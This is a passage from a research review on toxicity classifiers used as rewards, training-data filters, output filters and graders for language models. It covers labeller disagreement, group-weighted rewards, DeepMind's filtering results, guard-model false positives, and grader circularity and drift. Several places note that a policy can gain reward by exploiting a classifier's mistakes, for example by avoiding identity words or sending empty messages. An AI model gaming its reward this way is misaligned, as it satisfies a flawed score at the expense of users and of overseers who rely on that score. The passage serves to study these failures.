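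The resulting score mixes how bad a text is, how many people object to it, and how well the classifier interprets it. Suppose five people rate a comment from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The average is 0.8 whether one person chooses 4 and the rest choose 0, or four people choose 1 and the fifth chooses 0. The fraction of people who object is 20% in the first case and 80% in the second. But that fraction is 100% for both a mild insult and a death threat if everyone calls both toxic.

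The classifier then adds its own uncertainty. Suppose labellers object to every hostile use of a word and to no friendly use, both uses are equally common, and the classifier can't tell them apart. Its best score for each use is 0.5, the same score it gives a text that half of people object to. Perspective's score does not measure agreement among readers or, according to Hartmann and colleagues, severity.

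A policy loses the same amount of reward in all these cases. It can therefore gain reward by avoiding subjects people disagree about, or by writing in a style common in the classifier's training data.

### Two texts and two groups

Suppose 80% of labellers belong to a majority group and 20% to a minority group. If 5% of the majority and 60% of the minority object to text B, then 16% of all labellers object to it (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60%). If 20% of each group object to text C, then 20% of all labellers object to it.

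The table shows how often each text would count as toxic under different rules. The last column assumes that a classifier has learned these rates exactly, that the reward is the log-odds of "not toxic", and that β = 1.

| Rule | Text B | Text C | Effect of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| share of all labellers | 16% | 20% | favours B by a factor of 1.3 |
| majority of three random labellers | 6.9% | 10.4% | favours B by a factor of 1.6 |
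| majority of five random labellers | 3.2% | 5.8% | favours B by a factor of 1.9 |
| share of the group that objects most | 60% | 20% | favours C by a factor of 6 |

If a share p of people object to a text, the chance that a majority of three labellers will call it toxic is p²(3 − 2p). Using five labellers instead of three makes the label less noisy but strengthens the preference for B, because the minority view is then even less likely to win the vote.

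Under the first rule, the result depends on the mix of labellers. If the minority made up more than 27% of labellers, more people would object to B than to C, and C would receive the higher reward. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) makes the same point about reward models trained on human preferences, where a group's influence grows with its share of the data.

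If text A offended only 1% of each group, all four rules would rank it above both B and C. A policy will therefore usually choose an inoffensive text when it has one, and the choice of rule matters most on contested subjects, where every informative answer offends somebody. On those subjects, a reward based on the average gives only a small penalty for offending a small group. If everyone in the minority objects to a text and nobody else does, it gets the same 20% as text C. Over many prompts, the objections that remain after training would probably come disproportionately from small groups. If the reward is based on majority votes, those objections may barely reduce it.

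Scoring by the worst-off group also has faults. It would rank a text that 55% of the majority and 59% of the minority object to above text B, even though most people object to that text and only 16% object to text B. It also doesn't correct false positives. If 80% of the majority wrongly object to a harmless sentence about the minority, as in the comment about gay relatives, the highest group rate is 80% even if nobody in the minority objects.

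### What happens when language models train on these labels

No published experiment seems to have trained a policy on a toxicity classifier and then asked each group what it thought of the results. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) tested the general idea with sentiment. It trained GPT-2 for simulated users, 80% of whom preferred positive text and 20% short text. Training on a single reward for everyone produced positive text that was longer than the minority wanted. Training for whichever group had the lower reward produced text that was both positive and short. This conflict was easy to resolve because a text can be both, but people who disagree about an insult may have no such compromise.

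Ali and colleagues used real ratings from participants who judged 1,761 chatbot responses on gender-related subjects, with about three raters per response. The researchers then trained seven language models on these ratings by direct preference optimisation and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' outputs for toxicity. The table shows how much the toxicity score changed with different ways of handling disagreement.

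| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
| --- | --- |
| every rating | −0.242 |
| average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| majority vote | −0.158 |
| one person's rating | −0.146 |
| only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Disagreement seems to carry useful information. The amount of data explains part of the pattern, because raters fully agreed on only about 15% of responses. But the amount of data doesn't explain why one person's rating did so much worse than the average, since both give one rating per response.

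The choice of raters mattered less. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, a small but statistically significant difference. In the survey, men had rated the same responses as less toxic than women did, so the models' behaviour followed the raters' standards.

These results don't show whether any group was happier with the outputs, because a single model graded them all. There is also little evidence about whose judgement a model learns through reinforcement learning, because GRPO barely changed the model. When Ali and colleagues trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, GRPO lowered the toxicity score by only 0.020, compared with 0.159 for direct preference optimisation.

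### Predicting each labeller separately

A classifier can predict each labeller's rating separately and combine the predictions later. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each, from 17,280 people who had reported their gender, race, politics and other details. The network predicts a person's rating, from 0 to 4, by combining representations of the comment, the individual labeller and each group the labeller belongs to.

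A developer then fills twelve jury seats by describing the jurors, for example four Black women and eight people of any background. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median of those averages. In the two-group example, a jury with three minority seats would favour text B, since 19% of jurors would be expected to object to it and 20% to text C. With four minority seats, expected objections to B would rise to 23%, and the jury would favour C.

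The network's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. For Black labellers, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only each labeller's group had an error of 0.81, so about two thirds of the improvement came from information about individuals. A reward that represents each group by a single typical opinion would miss much of the disagreement.

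Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of online communities to choose juries. In the 16 juries they could analyse, the share of non-white members was on average 2.9 times that in the original pool. These juries changed about 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic, and the changes were concentrated on comments that divided the labellers. Nobody trained a policy on these juries' scores, but a reward that changes mainly on divisive text should change what a policy writes on divisive subjects.

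Modelling labellers individually does not help if the developer then averages their predicted judgements. Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of BERT on HateXplain, using majority labels, the full split of votes, or a separate output for each of 106 labellers. At test time they averaged the separate outputs. All three versions were 80–83% accurate on posts with unanimous labels, but only 58%, 58% and 55% accurate, respectively, on disputed ones. The figures for disputed posts are hard to interpret because the majority label still counts as correct, so a model that represented the minority well would score lower. The version with separate outputs was much less confident when it confused hate with offence (0.50, against 0.71 for the version trained on majority labels). A developer could use that lower confidence to identify disputed texts and send them to a person.

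*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) describes a method that requires knowing only each labeller's group. Its network predicts how members of group a would judge a text about group t. The developer sets a table of weights that determines how much each group's judgement counts, and can change it without retraining. In the paper's experiments, only the targeted group's predicted judgement counted. Under this rule, text B would score 60% if it were about the minority, and the harmless sentence that only the majority disliked would score zero. Unlike the worst-group rule, this rule can therefore reduce false positives as well as missed insults.

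On one hate-speech dataset, the network reached an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.55 for a method that adds the labeller's group to the text. It found 70% of toxic posts in its best group and 53% in its worst, a gap of 17 points, compared with 23 for the other method. Its F1 fell to 0.59 when software had to guess which group a post was about. The network did better than the alternatives but would still make a poor reward, since a policy could exploit the many toxic texts it misses.

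### Rewards that take account of groups

Other methods change the reward model or the training algorithm. *PAFO* (2026) trains a reward model on everyone's preferences, then fine-tunes copies of it on the minority's data. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) changes GRPO so that it compares each output's reward with rewards from the same preference group. Without this change, an output meant to satisfy a minority could get a negative advantage because the majority's rewards are higher.

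Small groups also supply little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that training for the worst-off group works poorly when that group is a minority, which is when such training is most needed. Their method uses all the data to learn what the groups' preferences have in common, and it raised its outputs' win rate in comparisons by up to 20%.

Matching the model to each user would avoid the need for a single standard. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) compared several ways of doing this for toxicity without retraining. Most brought the model closer to users' apparent sensitivity in most racial groups, but the best method differed by group, and one method made the match worse for users of mixed race. The paper inferred users' sensitivity from automatic toxicity scores, so a user who writes in a dialect that the classifier misreads could seem more tolerant of abuse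 than they are.

### Cost, choice and error

Collecting separate judgements is expensive. Goyal and colleagues needed 382,500 ratings for 25,500 comments and covered only two minority groups. The three models they trained, one on each rater pool's labels, usually did worse than Perspective, which had far more training data, but all three beat it on HateCheck's hate-speech sentences. Recruiting from targeted groups also means that the people most harmed by slurs and threats must read many of them. Gordon and colleagues add that a model built from labellers' personal details, such as sexual orientation, might leak them.

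Someone must also choose the jury, and Gordon and colleagues admit that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that others can challenge it. The right choice of jury depends on the labellers' role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three. If labellers only apply the developer's own standards, a representative pool has no value in itself. If they provide evidence about some fact, such as whether a remark hurts its targets, developers should ask more people and those best placed to know. If they have authority to decide on behalf of the public, they should be a fair sample of it.

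A stronger objection is that some disagreement is error, and preserving it would train the policy on mistakes. HateXplain allows a partial test because its labellers highlighted the words that justified their choice. If people disagreed because they had misread the post, those who chose different labels should have highlighted different words. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts split between "hate speech" and "offensive" and found that highlights overlapped about as much between labellers who disagreed (0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1) as between those who agreed (0.57). This counts against careless reading as the main cause. Some labellers may still have misunderstood the categories, and with three labellers for each post, a lone dissenter may still be mistaken.

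Rating errors do the most damage under rules that protect small groups. If only two members of a minority rate a text, one careless answer moves that group's score by 50 percentage points, and a worst-group reward may pass the whole change on to the policy. Aroyo and colleagues could identify unreliable raters because each person had judged all 350 conversations. Many of the labellers in the *Jury Learning* data had rated only 20 comments, so there is much less evidence for distinguishing unusual opinions from careless work.

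## The same classifiers as filters and as graders

Much of the evidence about how toxicity scores change language models comes from filtering, so it matters how closely filtering resembles reinforcement learning.

### Three places for a filter

Developers can filter the documents a model trains on, the outputs it samples, or the messages that pass through a live product. If a training-data filter wrongly removes a document, the model doesn't train on it, though it may learn the same words and facts from other documents. An output filter leaves the model unchanged. Software scores each text and has the model generate another if the score is too high. In a live product, a guard model checks the user's message, the reply or both, so a false positive can block a harmless question.

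Unlike a reward, a filter ignores differences between scores on the same side of its cut-off, and it has no further effect once every output passes. If a fraction p of a model's outputs passes, filtering divides the probability of each passing output by p, so the KL divergence from the unfiltered model is ln(1/p). That is 0.01 nats if 99% of outputs pass and 1.5 nats if 22% do. The policy that learned to send a student empty messages was allowed 20 nats. Ordinary filtering can therefore exploit a classifier's mistakes much less than a long reinforcement-learning run can, but a very low cut-off removes many texts that are probably harmless.

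### DeepMind's filtered models

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues tried very low cut-offs in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages, and three more models on versions of C4 without the documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective. These filters kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively.

For comparison, they recommend a range of 0.7 to 0.9 for moderating comments. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or higher, partly because its creators had already removed pages with words from a list of obscenities and slurs. More than 99% of the documents that the strictest filter removed must therefore have scored below 0.5. Welbl and colleagues warn that Jigsaw's work on reducing bias concentrated on higher scores and may not carry over to such low cut-offs.

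They also filtered outputs with a BERT classifier trained on Civil Comments. The software drew up to four samples and stopped at the first one scoring below 0.01. If none did, it used the lowest-scoring sample. Some set-ups added PPLM, one of the methods Xu and colleagues tested. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Method | No prompt | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
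| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| data filter, cut-off 0.2 | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| data filter, cut-off 0.1 | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| data filter, cut-off 0.05 | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| output filter | 1% | 5% | 31% |
| data filter at 0.05 and output filter | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| data filter at 0.05, output filter and PPLM | 0% | 1% | 8% |

The output filter alone did better than the strictest data filter on every kind of prompt, without removing any training data. The combined methods brought the rate close to zero except on toxic prompts.

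People also found the filtered models less toxic. Welbl and colleagues had 49 people rate 300 texts from each set-up, with at least three ratings per text. They included extra high-scoring texts and reweighted the results to correct for this. The average human toxicity rating fell roughly in step with the average Perspective score. The raters saw little difference between set-ups in grammar or in how well the text followed the prompt.

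The strictest data filter reduced the model's general ability. Its loss, the average surprisal per token, rose to about that of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from a long passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the smaller model's 41.9%. Training another model on a random 22% of C4 would show how much of this decline came from less data and how much from the choice of documents.

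### What still scored as toxic

After strong detoxification, most of the outputs that Perspective still rated as likely toxic were false positives. In DeepMind's summary of *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, the average Perspective score of outputs scoring above 0.75 stayed around 0.85 as detoxification became stronger, while their average human rating fell almost to zero. The result for the strongest combination is uncertain because only three of its rated texts scored above 0.75, but the same trend appeared across the weaker set-ups.

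Rarer toxicity alone would raise the share of flagged outputs that are false positives, but detoxification can also change which mistakes are common. For toxic prompts, among outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75, the correlation between its scores and human ratings was 0.65 for the unfiltered model and 0.13 for the model trained on the most strictly filtered data.

Welbl and colleagues print seven outputs to which Perspective gave high toxicity scores, from a model whose training data and outputs were both filtered. One describes a beer and scores 0.90, and another advertises double bass lessons and scores 0.95. Five of the seven contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell a slur for Hispanic people. Welbl and colleagues don't comment on this pattern, but it suggests that Perspective was reacting to fragments of words.

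Identity terms also became more common among the flagged texts. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's outputs scoring above 0.5, and in 30.2% of such outputs from the model with the strictest data filter. For "Muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged texts and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

The filtered model could reach the 30.2% figure without writing about gay people more often. Suppose the unfiltered model produces 1,000 flagged texts, 41 of them containing "gay". If filtering removes 90% of the others and none of the 41, the word appears in about 30% of the remaining texts.

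In reinforcement learning, a policy loses the most reward on the texts that the classifier still flags. If most of those texts are harmless, further training teaches the policy mainly to avoid words such as "gay" and "spiciness". This is an inference, since Welbl and colleagues did not train their models on the scores, but their results show how the classifier's mistakes could dominate late in training.

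### Text about and by marginalised groups

Data filtering made the models worse at predicting all kinds of text, some more than others. Welbl and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of different ethnic backgrounds. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for the sentences about women. Sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it, so the filter must have introduced a new bias rather than enlarged an existing one.

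Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English (AAE) than on tweets in white-aligned English, as Xu and colleagues had found with other detoxification methods. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on AAE, 5.53 compared with 4.77. Only 0.07% of C4's documents are in AAE, and filtering removed some of those.

Welbl and colleagues then used tweets in each dialect as prompts. Perspective rated the continuations of AAE prompts as more toxic, both before and after filtering, but people did not.

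| Measure | Model | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| at least one of 25 outputs above 0.5 on Perspective | unfiltered | 72% | 59% |
| | strictest data filter | 22% | 14% |
| average human toxicity rating, 0 to 1 | unfiltered | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| | strictest data filter | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The human ratings cover 100 texts per combination and have standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04, so they could miss a small difference. Still, a developer who relied on Perspective would conclude that the model needed more detoxification for AAE prompts. Stronger filtering would probably make the model even worse at AAE.

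### How a small average loss can hide a bias

A large increase in loss for one group is evidence of bias, but a small increase doesn't rule bias out. Welbl and colleagues prove this for output filtering. Suppose software accepts a text x with probability c(x), which is 1 if the text passes and a tiny number ε if it fails. (Without ε, the software could run forever on a prompt whose outputs all fail.) If the model's original probability for the text is p(x), the filtered probability is

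p′(x) = p(x)c(x)/Z

where Z is the average acceptance probability. Z is at most 1 and c(x) is at least ε, so p′(x) is at least ε·p(x). Loss per token is −ln of the text's probability divided by its number of tokens, n. Filtering can therefore raise it by at most

ln(1/ε)/n

With ε = 10⁻⁸ and a text of 500 tokens, the limit is 18.4/500, or 0.037. A rise from 2.40 to 2.44 could mean that the filtered system writes that text 100 million times less often relative to texts that pass, even though the rise would look harmless. The limit holds even if the classifier rejects every text that mentions a female actor.

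A similar limit applies to reinforcement learning with one reward for the whole output. If the reward runs from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy can make a text at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely than under the reference model. For a 500-token text, this adds at most 10/500 = 0.02 to the loss per token. Counting identity terms and comparing minimal pairs, as suggested earlier, would be more likely to reveal the change, provided developers compare total log-probabilities without dividing by length.

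### Whether to remove toxic text from training data

Removing toxic documents before training may also make a model harder to detoxify later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse.

They then applied several detoxification methods. One, steering, shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on a general set of preferred and rejected replies. The table gives Perspective scores from 0 to 100 for continuations of prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP).

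| Method | ToxiGen: C4 only | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RTP: C4 only | RTP: 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained on some 4chan text started out more toxic than the one trained without it, but ended up less toxic after each of these methods. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained on little toxic text uses the same internal features to represent toxicity and other concepts, so suppressing toxicity interferes with those concepts too. As evidence, they found that simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from a model's internal activations when its training data included 4chan text.

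The benefit is smaller if one compares models whose general language ability dropped by the same amount. Strong steering of the C4-only model and medium steering of the 4chan model gave similar losses on ordinary web text (2.88 and 2.85). At these settings, the 4chan model scored much better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. All the toxicity scores come from Perspective, so part of the improvement could come from avoiding words that Perspective rates as toxic.

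Data filtering seems to work better for removing specialised knowledge than for preventing toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats produced models that lacked dangerous knowledge and resisted later attempts to restore it. It says that filtering for toxicity does not seem to give lasting protection, and discusses one possible reason, which is that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. Another likely reason is that a model can compose an insult from ordinary English, without specialist knowledge.

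Filtering also removes harmless text about minorities, which adding 4chan posts would not replace. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filters described in those reports. The filters reduced harmful content but made vulnerable groups even less represented in the data.

### Guard models and harmless text

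Guard models share some of the older filters' mistakes. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four training-data filters with three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The filters were two word lists, one of sexual words and one of slurs, and two classifiers, one trained on Jigsaw's data and one based on posts from banned Reddit communities. The table shows how often five of the seven systems flagged sentences mentioning cisgender (not transgender) people and transgender people.

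| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| list of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| list of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

This comparison used only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so the rates would be much lower on ordinary text. The sentences about the two groups also differed in content. If web pages that mention transgender people are more often pornographic, part of the gap is not a mistake. All three guard models agreed more with the list of sexual words than with any of the other filters, which suggests that sexual vocabulary influenced their decisions.

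Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided which documents they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of the text flagged by filters and 91.3% of the text flagged by guard models, including a description of a film character as an "African-American drag queen". These percentages are not ordinary false-positive rates, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them. The guard models also judged each sentence as if a user had typed it into a chatbot, without the rest of the page.

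Error rates vary widely between models. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a moderator, flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. GPT-5.4 mini, a more recent model, flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 19% of the harmful ones. Dedicated guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but several missed more harm in categories outside their documented coverage.

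Many benchmark items are difficult on purpose, so rates on real traffic should be lower. The guard models in *PGuard* (2026) blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries in real traffic and 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless replies. If a guard model had a 4% chance of blocking each harmless message, independently of the others, someone who sent ten would have a 34% chance of having at least one blocked. In practice, mistakes probably cluster on certain subjects, so some users would encounter them far more often than others.

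Some newer guard models depend less on alarming words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its model, Arbiter, flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark, which include questions such as how to "kill" a computer process. But guard models can also flag harmless text that contains no alarming words. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that about half of the comments that GPT-4o wrongly called toxic in the Civil Comments dataset contained no offensive term.

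Writing a more precise policy may not solve this. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gave models one narrow criterion at a time and found that they sometimes applied a general sense of what is unsafe instead. For example, some flagged inoffensive descriptions of events. If a developer used such a model's score as a reward, the language model being trained would learn from the standard the scoring model applied, which could differ from the written one.

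### One tool as filter, reward and grader

When the same classifier filters a model's outputs and then grades what is left, its grades cannot show the mistakes it made as a filter. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 outputs are toxic, and a classifier flags 79% of toxic outputs and 3.3% of harmless ones, as Perspective did on Civil Comments. Filtering with it removes about 40 toxic outputs and 31 harmless ones. The table compares the true result with grades from the same classifier and from another that is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes.

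| | Actually toxic | Flagged by the same classifier | Flagged by the other classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| before filtering | 5.0% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| after filtering | 1.1% | 0% | 4.2% |

The classifier that did the filtering flags none of the remaining outputs. The other classifier correctly detects that some toxicity remains, but most of what it flags is harmless. A developer could estimate the true rate of toxicity by having people judge a random sample that includes both flagged and unflagged outputs.

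Welbl and colleagues used a separate BERT classifier to filter outputs so that Perspective would not both filter and grade them. But they used Perspective to filter the training data because it best matched the automatic evaluation. Their BERT classifier was also trained on Jigsaw's labels, so it probably shared some of Perspective's mistakes.

Hartmann and colleagues found in their 2026 review that this circularity was common. Researchers labelled datasets with Perspective's scores, trained models on those labels, and then graded the models with Perspective. DExperts, a method that steers a model with two smaller models trained on toxic and non-toxic text, followed this pattern. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a model that learns Perspective's biases will do well on tests based on Perspective, because the tests contain the same errors. They did not measure how much this inflated the results.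 Their examples come from labelling, filtering and guided decoding.

The same problem affects some of the reinforcement-learning experiments described earlier:

| Experiment | Source of the reward | Source of the grades |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | Perspective | Perspective |
| Lu and colleagues (*Quark*) | Perspective | Perspective and people |
| Ramamurthy and colleagues | film-review classifier | the same classifier and people |
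| *RLVER* | simulated user played by DeepSeek-V3 | by default, the same simulator |
| Cao and colleagues | film-review classifier | another film-review classifier |
| *Dr. Post-Training* | hate-speech classifier | another hate-speech classifier |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Amazon-review classifier | people |
| Han and colleagues | model that predicts hearts | hearts from live users |

The overlap matters less when the question is only whether a training method can raise a given score. Lu et al. and Ramamurthy et al. have better evidence than Wu et al. about what readers would think of the text, because they also asked people.

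Using the same classifier as the grader can be more misleading after reinforcement learning than after filtering. Filtering only selects from texts the model already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can train the model to produce more of whatever the classifier overrates.

### When the grader changes

Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective also made grades from different dates hard to compare. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports the rescoring of RealToxicityPrompts mentioned earlier, which took place in February 2023. The original scores dated from before September 2020. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The paper reports a 49% fall in toxic prompts, but the counts in its table, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

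Many of the changes were improvements. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for a question about developing an internet-connected product fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Some misspelled or compound swear words that the old version had missed now scored high. But even improvements make comparisons unfair when researchers copy older scores, as Lu and colleagues did for their untrained model.

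This affected HELM, a Stanford benchmark that compared 37 language models. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' saved outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of outputs counted as toxic changed for 13 models, which moved 24 models to a different rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd with the same outputs. The least toxic models mostly kept their positions.

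Detoxification methods were affected too. The average highest toxicity score for one method, UDDIA, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% months after its publication. Scores for older methods fell by different amounts, so adjusting every old result by the same percentage would not make them comparable.

Rescoring only the outputs also makes a model look less toxic on "toxic" prompts than it would if researchers had rescored the prompts as well. Researchers often report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and the old "toxic" group contains thousands of prompts that the newer version scores as non-toxic. These prompts tend to produce milder continuations.

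Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and rescore earlier outputs before comparing methods. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest rescoring a fixed set of texts each time and, if those scores change, rescoring all the earlier models' outputs.

### What researchers can measure after Perspective closes

Researchers can still score saved outputs with Perspective until it closes at the end of December 2026. After that, they can use the archive that Hartmann and colleagues built between May and August 2026, which covers 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, Civil Comments and HateCheck. Each record includes the query date and scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats.

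Researchers can use the archive to test how closely a new classifier matches Perspective's final version, or to measure how the scores for RealToxicityPrompts changed between 2020 and 2026. They can also look for bias in the scores of texts that mention particular groups. The archive contains identifiers rather than texts, so users must get the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

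The archive's list of datasets includes neither Wu and colleagues' outputs nor Lu and colleagues'. If those teams saved their outputs, other researchers could grade them with a new classifier or ask people to rate them. The new scores could be better evidence than another Perspective score because they would not come from the classifier that supplied the reward.

Someone could approximately repeat either experiment by training a new classifier to imitate the archived scores and using it as the reward. The new classifier would probably match Perspective well on ordinary comments, but less well on the unusual text that a policy may learn to write when it optimises a score.

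## Changes to the classifier, the reward and the training loop

Most repairs to toxicity classifiers start with the training data, because that is where words such as "gay" became linked with toxicity.

### Rebalancing, filtering and relabelling

Developers can weaken such a link by adding harmless comments that contain the word. For "gay" in the Wikipedia data, it would take roughly 4,300 added comments to bring the toxic share down from 57% to the average for all comments. This helps only with words the developers thought to list, and the added comments need to resemble the text the classifier will score. If they all came from encyclopedia articles, the classifier might learn only that "gay" is harmless in encyclopedic prose.

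In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested methods that need no new data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 86,000 tweets from the Founta collection. In one method, debiased training, they paired the classifier with a simple model that uses only a suspect feature, such as a count of swear words and identity terms. The simple model accounts for whatever that feature predicts, so the classifier gains less from learning it. They discarded the simple model after training. In another method, they trained only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for a classifier to learn, on the theory that shortcuts make the other tweets easy.

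The table gives the share of harmless tweets that each version flagged. Dashes mark combinations that the paper's main results leave out.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Neutral identity term | Swear word | African American English (AAE) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary | 94.2% | 10.2% | 64.7% | 16.8% |
| debiased against listed words | 90.4% | 11.2% | 44.6% | – |
| debiased against dialect | – | – | – | 16.1% |
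| random third of the data | 94.1% | 9.3% | 67.2% | 16.7% |
| hardest third of the data | 94.5% | 6.3% | 62.0% | 13.7% |
| some AAE tweets relabelled | – | – | – | 12.7% |

Debiased training reduced false positives on swearing by 20 points, but the classifier still flagged 45% of harmless tweets with a swear word and lost four points of accuracy. Part of the accuracy loss may not be real, since the test labels probably contain the same bias as the training labels. Training on the hardest tweets helped with identity terms and African American English but barely with swearing.

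Relabelling reduced the dialect error most. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 translate tweets in African American English (AAE) into white-aligned English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier classified the translation as harmless, they changed the tweet's label. They changed 954 of 8,260 toxic AAE labels, and agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50. On tweets from people who had reported their race, the ordinary classifier flagged 12.6% of those by African Americans and 7.2% of those by white authors. A classifier trained on the relabelled tweets flagged 10.6% and 6.9%.

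The translations sometimes removed a swear word along with the dialect, turning "if you fuck with this" into "if you like this", so the method partly corrected for swearing. Zhou and colleagues warn against using machine translation this way in practice and recommend recruiting AAE speakers as labellers.

They didn't train a language model on the repaired classifiers, and a lower false-positive rate doesn't guarantee a better reward. If a repair moves a harmless sentence's toxicity score from 0.55 to 0.45, a moderator with a cut-off of 0.5 no longer removes the sentence, but a language model trained on the score still loses most of the reward it lost before the repair.

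### A reward trained on identity labels

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, used a repaired classifier for reinforcement learning. They trained BERT on the Civil Comments data to do six tasks at once, predicting whether a comment was toxic, in what way, and which genders, religions, races and sexual orientations it mentioned. They hoped that a network trained to recognise identities separately would be less likely to treat them as signs of toxicity. This classifier found 90% of toxic comments, and 89% of the comments it flagged were toxic. The figures for a version trained on the toxicity label alone were 71% and 83%.

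They then used the toxicity output as the reward to train GPT-2 (124 million parameters) with PPO to continue sentence openings with up to 20 tokens. They tested the model on openings about people from different identity groups. Perspective scored 20 continuations of each opening, and the table shows the highest score for each opening, averaged across openings.

| Openings about | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
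| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| women | 0.525 | 0.223 | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| men | 0.493 | 0.215 | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| European Americans | 0.462 | 0.214 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
| African Americans | 0.499 | 0.220 | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 0.455 | 0.220 | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 0.505 | 0.233 | 81.1 | 74.2 |
| religious groups | 0.493 | 0.243 | 71.2 | 95.1 |

Toxicity scores fell by about half or more for every group, and the gap between African Americans and European Americans shrank from 0.037 to 0.006. But perplexity rose by a third for religion, and Faal and colleagues do not explain why. The policy may have written less coherently about religion or drifted off the subject.

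The experiment doesn't show that the identity labels helped the policy, because Faal and colleagues trained no policy on the simpler classifier for comparison. They also didn't count how often the continuations still mentioned the group. The fall in perplexity for African, Asian and Latino Americans could come from blander text.

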